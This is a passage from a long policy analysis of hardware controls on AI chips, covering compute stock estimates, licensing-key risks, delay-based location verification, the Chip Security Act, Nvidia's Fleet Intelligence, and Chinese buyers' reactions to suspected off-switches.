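The older chips would be a small share of a very large total. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that chipmakers had sold computing power equivalent to 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Because installation takes time, only about 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running by then.

An H100-equivalent is a measure of computing power, and newer chips such as Google's TPUv7, which counts as about 2.3, count for more than one. The figures in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* cover deliveries and do not subtract retired chips. Most of the individual estimates could be about 1.5 times too high or too low.

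The stock tripled in 2025. In Epoch's latest count of new sales, quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the whole stock grew 2.5-fold a year, the 20 million would become 50 million by the end of 2026 and more than 300 million by the end of 2028. If the first chips with embedded switches shipped then, they would quickly outnumber the older ones, but the older ones would still have about 15 times the computing power of everything sold by the end of 2025.

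A regulator could get firmware limits onto many of these chips by dealing with a few owners. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. But Google and Amazon also design some of their own chips, so a regulator would have to rely on them to write and sign the firmware that limits those chips.

The other 29% is harder to reach. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch could trace 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips (apparently also H100-equivalents, given the total) to an owning company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller or unknown owners. Epoch had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, although it had searched only for large sites.

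Petrie suggests that governments could order owners to update, or make updating a condition of the warranty and of easier approval for future purchases. None of these measures would persuade an owner who bought smuggled chips and has no warranty to lose. If only 1% of the 20 million H100-equivalents never received the update, that would leave 200,000 without it, 12 times the number of chips Meta used for Llama 3.

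Regulators also cannot compel some foreign chipmakers to cooperate. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. An American regulator could ask Nvidia to sign new firmware, but it could not make Huawei do so.

### When the licensing authority fails

A licence system can fail even if nobody attacks a chip. Anyone who steals the authoriser's key can issue unlimited licences. If a fire or an attack destroys every copy of the key, nobody can issue new licences, and chips with embedded switches become permanently unusable once their allowances run out.

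Keeping backups of the key in several places protects the authority against losing it, but each extra copy could be stolen. Suppose that each copy independently has a 1% chance of theft and a 1% chance of destruction in a given year. Keeping three copies instead of one cuts the risk of losing them all from 1% to one in a million, but raises the risk of a theft from 1% to about 3%. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in secure hardware and requiring several parties to cooperate to use the key.

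Recovering from the theft of a signing key is easier with firmware than with silicon. The maker can release an update with a new public key, and honest owners can install it. The thieves would refuse the update and keep signing licences for their own chips, but updated chips would reject licences signed with the stolen key. In Petrie's main silicon design, the public key is part of the circuit. This protects it from tampering, but the chip will always accept licences signed with the stolen key.

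He proposes using different keys for different batches of chips to limit the damage from a stolen key. If 4 million chips used 40 keys, one theft would unlock 100,000 chips, still enough for six clusters the size of Meta's. Each new key would presumably also require a change to the patterns the factory uses to print the chips.

Ordinary breakdowns are more likely than theft. If owners renew only when a licence expires, and expiry dates are spread evenly over 5.8 days, a one-day failure of the licensing servers would stop about 17% of the chips. One spare licence on each chip would prevent this. With embedded switches, owners cannot store licences for later, but could renew well before the allowance runs out. Petrie suggests making licences last for days and giving owners an emergency way to receive them, such as a satellite link or a courier with a storage drive.

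A power cut would be worse, because the embedded blocks return to zero when the chip loses power. If the licensing service were also down, an entire data centre could be unable to compute even after its electricity was restored. The simple firmware design works better in this case, because a chip can start up on a licence already in its memory.

Faulty blocks could also shut down chips whose owners have done nothing wrong. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, a chip with 10,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of at least one failure. Among 4 million chips, about 40,000 would have a failure each year. Petrie thinks that engineers can manage this risk with the methods they use for a chip's other circuits. Spare logic would help, but an attacker might be able to use it to work around a locked block.

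A regulator can also withhold a licence by mistake or in an unrelated dispute. Longer licences give the owner time to object, and the reduced speed in RAND's scheme would limit the damage. Both would also help an owner who had decided to leave. With 18-day licences and no spares, a departing state would have up to 18 days of full computing power. Under RAND's scheme, it would then keep 1% of that power for as long as the chips lasted. To regain full power, its engineers would have to break the control, but they would have the chips in their own laboratories and no further need for secrecy.

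## Checking a chip's location by signed replies

Some AI chips can already report their location, but no one has yet built one that needs a government licence to run. Nvidia gives customers software that can show which country a chip is in, and on 30 November 2026 it announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use it. In early December, Congress was close to passing a law that would require companies to verify the location of exported AI chips.

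Location checks are meant to catch smugglers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that enforces export rules, has relied mainly on paperwork and site visits. Smugglers often buy through shell companies, as in the Malaysian case in the introduction. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, these companies disappear once the chips are on their way to China, and a shipment can contain a handful of chips or 10,000. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory location checks, cites an estimate of 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, worth $5–7 billion. But according to Infobae, Nvidia said in October 2026 that the diversion found by authorities and journalists was insignificant compared with the computing power China already has.

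### From delay to distance

To check a chip's location, a trusted server (called a landmark) at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Because the number is new each time, the chip's owner cannot prepare the reply in advance.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, and the message has to go there and back. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip is at most

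200 × t ÷ 2 = 100t km

away. A reply after 10 ms puts it within 1,000 km. The real distance is usually much shorter, because cables rarely run straight, and the network equipment and the chip's signing circuit also take time. The landmark could subtract an allowance for signing, but if it subtracted 2 ms and the chip needed only 0.5 ms, the limit would be 150 km too small.

The formula also assumes that the whole route is fibre. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond, so an owner with a chain of microwave towers could keep the chip about 50% farther away than the formula implies.

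| Round trip | Greatest distance through fibre | Greatest distance by radio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 20 ms | 2,000 km | 3,000 km |

Sanya, one of the southernmost cities in China, is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore. If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 13 ms, it cannot be in Sanya, even with a radio link. A chip in southern Malaysia should be able to reply that quickly over an ordinary connection. The check is harder near a border. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a reply to a landmark there would have to arrive within about 0.9 ms to rule out a chip in China.

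The CAIS Action Fund says the method can locate a chip to within about 50 miles (80 km). To guarantee that from a single measurement, the landmark would need to receive a reply through fibre within 0.8 ms, so the landmark would have to be close to the data centre and have an almost direct connection to it.

Several landmarks can narrow the area. If one reply puts a chip within 1,000 km of Singapore and another puts it within 600 km of Bangkok, the chip must be where the two circles overlap, around the Gulf of Thailand.

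An owner can delay a chip's reply but cannot make the signal travel faster. A delay only makes the chip look further away, so it doesn't help an owner hide a move. For this reason, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the method harder to fool than satellite navigation, although less precise. Satellite signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

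Network congestion can make a chip that is close enough look too far away. The landmark can correct for this by sending many requests and keeping the fastest reply, because a chip that is actually too far away will fail every time. If each attempt by a chip that is close enough has a 10% chance of being fast enough, and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance of producing at least one good reply.

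### What the landmark cannot see

A quick reply proves that the chip's key was near the landmark at that moment. This would have helped in the alleged Super Micro scheme, because a dummy server has no key to sign with. But the reply doesn't show who is using the chip. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia over the internet, and their signed replies will correctly place them in Malaysia. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), renting is now one of the easiest ways for restricted companies to get round the export rules.

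The Commerce Department has a separate rule for this, in force since 19 November 2026. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, exporters need a licence for certain shipments to overseas data centres that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and some other countries. A data centre can also need one if it starts renting its existing chips to these companies on that scale. To enforce the rule, officials need to know who the customers are, and signed replies to a landmark don't identify them.

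If a chip doesn't reply to the landmark, its location remains unknown. The chip might be in China, but it might also be broken, switched off, in a warehouse or in a data centre that its owner keeps off the internet. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, which is when many smugglers divert chips. A controller could set a deadline for the first reply after delivery, so that it eventually notices chips that never reach their declared destination.

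Meta's Llama 3 run, used earlier, had one fault per 2,880 accelerator-days. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about 35 faults a day. If each fault kept a chip offline for a week, about 240 chips would be failing to reply at any time. If a smuggler took 100 chips from sites all over the world, their missing replies could pass for ordinary faults. Faults could not plausibly explain the loss of 10,000 chips, or of 100 from a site that had only 500.

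A chip's failure to reply can help inspectors decide where to look, but it doesn't prove smuggling. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that even an imperfect check is useful as an early warning, because BIS could respond faster and smugglers would run a higher risk of being caught.

### Confidential computing

The chip signs its replies with hardware that engineers built for confidential computing, which is meant to stop cloud providers from reading their customers' data. Encryption protects data in storage and on the network, but a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Confidential computing keeps the program and the decrypted data in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The hardware encrypts data that leaves this area, for example on the way from an ordinary processor to an accelerator.

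Before sending any secrets, the customer needs evidence that the protected area is genuine. The accelerator provides this evidence by attestation. In a location check, it uses the same signing ability to sign a random number from a landmark. James Petrie told Transformer that, according to Nvidia's documents, the company's processors already contain the necessary key. Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100.

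Developers could also use these signatures to keep records of AI work. A device could sign fingerprints of the training code and data before a run and a fingerprint of the finished model afterwards. An auditor could then check, without seeing the model, that the developer had used the approved code. IFP wants such records to show, for example, that a model passed a safety test.

Today's hardware can't support such detailed claims. IFP says nobody can yet prove how they trained a model without giving others full access to it. It proposes adding a processor that checks the data going in and out of the AI chip, inside a tamper-responsive enclosure, and recommends a three-year research programme costing about $30 million. Purely mathematical proofs need no special hardware, but IFP considers that they currently require far too much computation for AI work.

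Confidential computing also doesn't stop the operator from running other software that leaves a gap in the records. If a cluster produced valid records for 20 hours a day over 54 days, the missing hours would add up to nine days of computing. An auditor could ask about the gaps, but an honest operator would have some too, because of repairs and idle time.

### When the owner is the attacker

Confidential computing was designed to protect customers who don't trust a cloud provider's software or staff. Smuggling is harder to defend against because the smuggler has the chip and can take it to a laboratory. Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its version could withstand laboratory attacks. Later that year, academic researchers defeated similar protections in widely used server processors with physical access and inexpensive equipment.

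Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access might be able to extract the key that an AI chip uses for location checks. A smuggler with a chip in China could then copy its key to a computer in Malaysia, which would send replies with valid signatures and the delay expected of a chip in Malaysia.

Soon after the Chip Security Act appeared, Joseph Hoefer raised a related objection in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (2025). Hoefer argued that owners could easily disable location signals or send them through a proxy, a computer that passes on other computers' messages. A proxy without the key doesn't help a smuggler, because it has to forward the question to the real chip and wait for the answer, and the extra delay reveals the distance. But Hoefer is right that an owner can disconnect the chip.

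A smuggler can disconnect chips for free, but faking their replies means extracting a separate key from each one. If extraction cost $2,000 a chip (an invented figure), a smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $20 million, plus the fixed cost of developing the method. The $20 million is about 7% of the chips' value at $30,000 each, so a large smuggler might well pay it. But smugglers have no reason to pay unless someone investigates chips that don't reply. How well the key must be protected therefore depends partly on how many inspectors the controller has.

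Tee and Happel suggest identifying chips by their hardware characteristics instead of stored keys. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100% accuracy in small tests. Checking a whole fleet would require extremely high accuracy, because with 4 million chips, an error rate of one in a thousand would mean 4,000 mistakes in every round of checks.

### The price of a check

The software is cheap because the chips already have the communication hardware. IAPS estimates that a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites another IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5–12.5 million a year. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the operator can use existing servers, which may be possible since the H100 demonstration ran on Google's cloud.

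Even the highest figure, $12.5 million a year, is small compared with the price of the chips. It comes to about $3 a year per chip for 4 million accelerators. With only 100,000 chips it would be $125 each, still less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 chip. O'Gara and colleagues add that honest owners could save money on compliance, because they could easily show that they still have their chips.

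In September 2026 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, found delay-based checks more cost-effective than physical inspections, but concluded that the best system would probably combine them with a small number of inspections. Sworn declarations cost very little, but a shell company that plans to disappear has little to fear from signing a false one.

Combining landmarks with inspections could be cheaper than inspections alone, as an example with invented figures shows. If a site visit costs $20,000, monthly visits to 500 data centres cost $120 million a year. If landmarks cost $12.5 million a year and inspectors visit only the 5% of sites that look suspicious each month, the total is $18.5 million. But inspectors also have to choose some sites at random, or they would never visit a smuggler with stolen keys.

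Avellar and Grunewald suggest a live video tour, in which an auditor directs someone at the site, as a step between delay-based checks and visits. A tour is cheaper than a visit but easier to fake, possibly with AI-generated video. They would start with delay-based checks and follow up anything unusual with video or visits.

### The Chip Security Act

Delay-based checks first appeared in American export rules under President Biden. His AI Diffusion Rule set up a form of advance approval for certain foreign data centres. According to Rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, applicants had to be able to verify that chips had stayed in the country they were sold to, and the rule listed delay-based checks as one possible method. President Trump scrapped the rule in May 2025 (Chatham House, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*, 2026).

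Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act the same month, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. Companies would have 180 days after the bill became law to put a location verification system in place. In its AI Action Plan in July, the White House called for the government to explore location verification.

Companies could use inspections or sworn declarations instead of signals, according to Infobae, which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. The CAIS Action Fund says this allows for data centres with no outside connection, where an auditor could count the chips or an American company that controls the site could certify that they are there. Companies would keep the location data and report credible evidence of diversion or tampering to the government. Accepting inspections and declarations makes the bill easier to comply with, but it also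 allows weaker evidence.

Industry groups opposed the bill. In July 2025 several of them, including the Semiconductor Industry Association, asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility first. The association, whose members include Nvidia, objected again in March 2026, describing the requirements as untested and possibly unworkable.

Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia representatives had privately said they could meet its requirements, though they never put this in writing. Nvidia has not confirmed this. Even if Nvidia's engineers know how to build location checks, the association could still be right that nobody has tested them on millions of chips in many countries.

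The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Its supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The Senate's version of the defence bill included it, but The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported in November that the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

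On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval that supporters needed to include the bill in the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed and made only minimal changes to the text, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bills had also cleared the stage when the White House usually lobbies for final changes, but Congress still had to pass the package.

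The package also includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more say over advanced chip exports, and the Match Act, which would press American allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The House has separately passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department require licences for some remote use of controlled chips.

The Senate has also passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would reward people who report smuggling. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that whistleblowers could receive 10–30% of the resulting fines. When a chip stops replying, the landmark can't show why, but an employee might know that the chip is on its way to China.

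### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia began building its own system before Congress required one. In December 2025 TRT World reported that the company had privately demonstrated software for estimating a chip's location, using confidential computing and the delay in the chip's communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia presented the software mainly as a tool for managing data centres, and released it for general use in May 2026 as Fleet Intelligence.

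TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes how Fleet Intelligence works. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers. The program reads data from the chips without changing how they run and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia operates. It works on Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but only Blackwell and Vera Rubin provide signed attestations through the service. The customer could falsify an unsigned report because it controls the server that sends the report.

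Nvidia's location-checking program was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Nvidia made it a condition for cloud companies in Southeast Asia seeking official partner status. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* notes that partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips, so the company can apply commercial pressure. The program was still voluntary elsewhere, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every user.

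The announcement of 30 November went further. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud companies that specialise in AI to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that would verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. Nvidia will also keep visiting customers after delivery to check that the chips are still there.

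Nvidia has not said when the requirement will begin or exactly how it will verify locations in an audit. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that the company has not disclosed any penalties for refusing.

Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. That number equals about 2.5% of the roughly 4 million it shipped to data centres in 2023 alone. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, 100,000 processors would make up only 1.5% of the computing power chipmakers had sold by the end of 2025. The number is also smaller than the estimated 140,000 chips smugglers took to China in 2024.

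The customers who volunteered are probably not those most likely to smuggle. The new requirement should reach riskier customers, but only if Nvidia knows who they are. A shell company that buys servers from a distributor may never apply to become a partner, and its chips would then be missing from the system. To find these chips, Nvidia would need to compare the chips that report to it with a complete list of those it has sold.

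### Finding a chip without stopping it

A location check doesn't affect a chip's performance, so a chip that has moved to China will go on working there even after a landmark detects the move. Its new owner can also uninstall the location software. The controller can only act against people and companies within its reach, for example by fining the exporter or refusing to sell it more chips. CNAS (2025) recommended location software partly because it would show which chips had gone missing and which exporters had handled them.

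Detecting missing chips could still limit the damage if the controller acts quickly. In the Super Micro indictment, prosecutors allege that an intermediary bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, of which about $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025 (Exame, *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático*, 2026). If the first missing servers had triggered an investigation, the supplier might have held back later deliveries, but the servers already in China would have been just as useful to their owners.

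The Chip Security Act does not require anything stronger. Under the passage that the CAIS Action Fund quotes, nobody may read the bill as requiring features that hinder a chip, such as an off-switch or a geofence (a control that limits a chip outside a permitted area). The Fund says the bill "explicitly forbids" off-switches, but a chip maker could apparently still add one voluntarily. Nvidia says its chips have no remote off-switch, which also matters to buyers in China.

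Foster wants to go further with a bill he plans to introduce in 2027, which would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor verify its licence before connecting. His party is due to take control of the House in January, but he has not yet published the bill's text, so it is unclear who would issue the licences or what an unlicensed chip could still do.

Such a licence could depend on a location check. A chip would receive its next allowance only after replying from an approved place, so a chip smuggled into China would stop working when its last allowance ran out. Disconnecting the chip would no longer help the smuggler, because it couldn't receive new allowances offline. The smuggler would have to extract the chip's key or defeat the licence check.

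## Buyers who suspect a remote off-switch

A legal buyer with another supplier can avoid an on-chip control by buying different chips, while a smuggler has to defeat it. Buyers who suspect a control can switch suppliers before one exists. In 2025 the Chinese government challenged Nvidia over an off-switch that the company says it never built.

### The summons over the H20

Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market after Washington tightened its export rules in 2023, making the chip weak enough to stay within the new limits. The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. DW's *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC.

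On 31 July China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain the H20 chip's security risks and provide proof, according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). The regulator gave as its reasons that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's "tracking and location" and "remote shutdown" technologies were already mature, according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*.

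The earlier demonstration on an H100 gave the tracking claim some basis. The shutdown claim was weaker, because off-switches for AI chips had only been proposed. The regulator did not describe any test of an H20.

Nvidia denied the same day that its chips had a backdoor (a hidden way in) for remote access or control. The following week it published *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* in English and Chinese. The company argued that a built-in switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and would damage trust in American technology. It compared the idea to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake of a car it has sold. Nvidia did not object to optional software that the customer controls, such as a feature for finding a lost phone.

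These arguments are strongest against a secret switch triggered by a remote command. Petrie's proposed licensing schemes have no such command, and the owner would know about the licences. But a signing key could still be stolen or misused.

Chinese buyers couldn't easily check Nvidia's denial, because nobody knows how to examine a whole chip without destroying it. Even an accurate denial would cover only the present. Nvidia signs its chips' firmware, so it could in principle add a licence check later. An owner could refuse the update, but would then miss security fixes.

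By 12 August Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reports that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work. Nvidia sold only about $50 million of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, less than 0.1% of its $57 billion in revenue.

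### H200s waiting in Hong Kong

In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, and a Commerce Department rule followed in January 2026. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, the rule capped shipments to China at half the number sold to American customers for domestic use. An independent US laboratory had to test the chips, buyers had to follow compliance procedures, and the chips faced a 25% tariff when they passed through the United States.

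Chinese officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they needed, and considered allowing imports only for companies that also bought Chinese chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. In July, Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that more Chinese buyers had US licences but few chips had arrived.

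ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries under Beijing's import licences by late August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that each company's US licence apparently covered up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia told US securities regulators in August that the Chinese government had restricted some H200 sales.

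The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) gives the number of American approvals. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* gives figures for the Chinese side, mostly from unnamed sources.

| What the figure covers | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| US approvals for Chinese buyers, December 2025 to May 2026, including some AMD chips | About 880,000 |
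| H200s that Beijing might allow, as reported in July 2026 | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland, November 2026 | About 600,000 |
| H200s that several large internet companies had each obtained by then | About 10,000 |

The Hong Kong figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At $30,000 a chip, 600,000 H200s would be worth $18 billion. But for the quarter that ended on 25 October, Nvidia reported only $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China from Hopper, the product family that includes the H200. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet counted most of the chips as sold, or the estimate is too high.

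On 17 November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China. It gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips* notes that the decision came as Washington was increasing its scrutiny of the company's Chinese sales. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned the week before amid a scandal involving alleged chip smuggling. The board reinstated him later that month.

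In early December Huang told Congress that Nvidia should still be able to sell to China. Trump had said on 20 November that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and would accept no sales at all. The US rule still allowed H200 exports in principle, but as far as public reports show, Nvidia had not resumed shipments and Beijing had not begun approving large imports by the time Huang testified.

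### Did fear of an off-switch reduce sales?

Prices help show whether buyers or a government held back sales. If Chinese companies had feared an off-switch, fewer of them would have wanted the chips, and prices should have fallen. If a government was keeping out chips that companies still wanted, prices should have risen.

The price of Nvidia's H200 chips in mainland China doesn't suggest that buyers widely feared a remote off-switch. One of CNA's sources said sellers there were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, about three times the price a year earlier. This is one person's account, and the AI boom would have pushed prices up anyway. But ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. Any reason they had to suspect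 Nvidia of hiding an off-switch in the H200 would have applied to that card too.

So governments held back H200 sales more than buyers did. By mid-2026 Beijing was probably the main obstacle, since Washington had approved over four times as many chips as Beijing reportedly might let in.

Much of the evidence suggests that China wanted to support its own chipmakers. The planning agency and the industry ministry handled the talks with H200 buyers, whereas the internet regulator had led the H20 dispute. Officials reportedly wanted companies to use Nvidia's chips for training and Chinese chips for inference (running finished models). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at CSET, says in UA.News' *Nvidia stops sales of advanced AI chips in China* that China largely refused the H200s because it preferred to develop its own industry.

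But fear of a shutdown could lead to the same rule on inference. Customers notice at once when the chips that answer their questions stop, while a halted training run can resume from a saved copy once other chips are available. The requirement to keep most H200s outside the mainland is easier to interpret. It would protect demand for Chinese chips at home and perhaps reduce the risk of spying on networks inside China, but it wouldn't protect a Chinese company from a remote shutdown, because its chips in Malaysia could stop just as suddenly.

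The American terms made the H200 more expensive and slower to obtain. But hundreds of thousands of chips were waiting in Hong Kong, and the terms cannot explain that delay if, as seems likely, the chips had already passed the American checks. The terms may also have made Beijing more suspicious, because they required the chips to stop at an American laboratory, where Beijing could fear they would be secretly altered.

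The H20's limited performance may explain some of its poor sales, but it doesn't explain the H200's, because Chinese chips had yet to match some of the H200's capabilities. Experts cited in The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* say that Nvidia's chips give faster results and that Chinese alternatives use more power and cost more.

Nvidia's revenue from China grew before the H20 dispute, from $7.1 billion in 2021 to $17.1 billion in 2024, according to figures in Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot*. China's share of Nvidia's total revenue fell from 26% to 13% over the same period because sales elsewhere grew faster.

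The best evidence that fear of remote control mattered is the guidance of August 2025. It was strictest for government and security work, where a foreign off-switch would be most dangerous. But the government can also steer those users most easily, so the guidance might have been strictest there whatever the motive. Chen, in *For Nvidia*, notes that the summons came days after US–China trade talks and two weeks after Washington had allowed the H20 back, so the summons may have been partly a bargaining move.

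The public record doesn't show how much weight Chinese officials gave to each reason. They may sincerely fear an off-switch and also find that fear a convenient argument for buying Chinese chips. No one has shown that either chip had an off-switch, so the two episodes are weak evidence of how buyers would respond to one that a seller disclosed.

### The Clipper chip

Thirty years earlier, the US government had offered buyers a chip with a disclosed control. In April 1993 it announced Clipper, a chip developed by the National Security Agency to encrypt telephone calls. The government wanted to give people strong protection against eavesdroppers while keeping a way for the police to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it. Investigators with legal authority could obtain both halves and decrypt the calls.

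Clipper was voluntary. Americans could legally buy other encryption products, and PGP, a free program for encrypting email, had been available since 1991. Clipper had a possible advantage abroad, because the US government restricted exports of strong encryption but more readily licensed products whose keys it could obtain. This was an early attempt to use a built-in control to allow sales that export rules would otherwise have blocked. But foreign customers had little reason to want a telephone whose calls American officials could decrypt.

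AT&T sold a Clipper device that plugged into an ordinary telephone and cost more than $1,000. The Justice Department ordered about 9,000 of them to help start the market, but few private buyers followed. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, found that users could keep the chip's encryption while blocking the government's access. The project had effectively ended by 1996.

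Nvidia cites Clipper as proof that built-in backdoors are insecure and drive customers away. The company is right that a central store of keys is an attractive target, but the flaw Blaze found let a chip's owner avoid government surveillance and didn't let outsiders listen to the owner's calls. It is therefore more relevant to the risk that chip owners will circumvent an AI licensing scheme than to the risk that outsiders will hack it.

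The poor sales don't clearly show distrust, because the device was expensive and few people in 1994 wanted to buy telephone encryption from any seller. The government also kept the encryption method secret, so independent experts could not check it as they could a published one. Still, public opposition was strong, and customers who wanted encryption could get it without handing over their keys.

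### ASML's machines in Taiwan

TSMC had to buy its most advanced production equipment from ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips and cost up to $380 million each. In May 2024 Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people, that ASML and TSMC could remotely disable the machines in Taiwan if China invaded. American officials had privately raised concerns about an invasion, and ASML had told Dutch officials that it could shut the machines down.

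TSMC kept buying ASML's machines. It had no equal alternative, and it had less to fear from the reported remote off-switch than a Chinese company would from an American one. The switch's reported purpose was to keep the machines from an invader, which TSMC had its own reasons to want. The machines also need regular maintenance and spare parts from ASML, so a factory that fell out with ASML would eventually lose the use of them anyway, and a remote switch would mainly make that happen faster.

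Kellerman, in *This Chip will Self-Destruct*, describes a similar dependence on the F-35, an American fighter aircraft that many allies fly. He writes that rumours of a secret off-switch were false, but that the aircraft needs software updates, maintenance and intelligence data that the United States could withhold. Buyers can be vulnerable to a supplier even without an off-switch. AI chips are less dependent, because an owner who refuses updates can keep using them for years. An operating licence would make the chips much more like the F-35, since they would need regular help from abroad to keep working.

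### When a control loses a sale and when it permits one

Opponents of on-chip controls argue that foreign customers will leave American suppliers rather than accept surveillance or a possible shutdown. Transformer reports the concern that Huawei could become the more viable choice, although its chips are still well behind in quality and scale. Kellerman thinks the ability to track and disable the world's AI chips would be "an enormous transfer of power to one actor: America", and doubts other countries would accept it.

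Huang also argues that if American companies are banned from selling to China, Chinese companies will develop better chips of their own. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in January 2026 that selling chips to China would instead help the Chinese chip industry, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). The H200 episode gives Huang's argument limited support at best, because Beijing kept favouring Chinese chips after Washington lifted the ban.

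But if Huang is right about bans, that is a reason to consider on-chip controls, which might persuade Washington to allow sales it would otherwise forbid. O'Gara and colleagues made this commercial case for chip makers. The H200 rule relied on conditions that applied before delivery or depended on the buyer's cooperation. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) cites a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist. If those chips had needed a renewable licence to operate, Washington could have stopped renewing it once it found out.

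Buyers would take that possibility into account. Suppose that a chip is worth v to a buyer and costs p. There is a probability h that the controller will shut it down, which would cost the buyer L. If the best alternative would give the buyer a net benefit of A, the buyer prefers the controlled chip when

v − p − hL > A

The highest shutdown risk the buyer will accept is therefore (v − p − A)/L. In the invented example below, the chip is worth $60,000 and costs $30,000, and a shutdown would cost $100,000, including the interrupted work.

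| Best alternative | Net benefit of the alternative (A) | Highest acceptable shutdown risk |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good and equally cheap | $30,000 | 0% |
| Somewhat worse | $20,000 | 10% |
| None | $0 | 30% |

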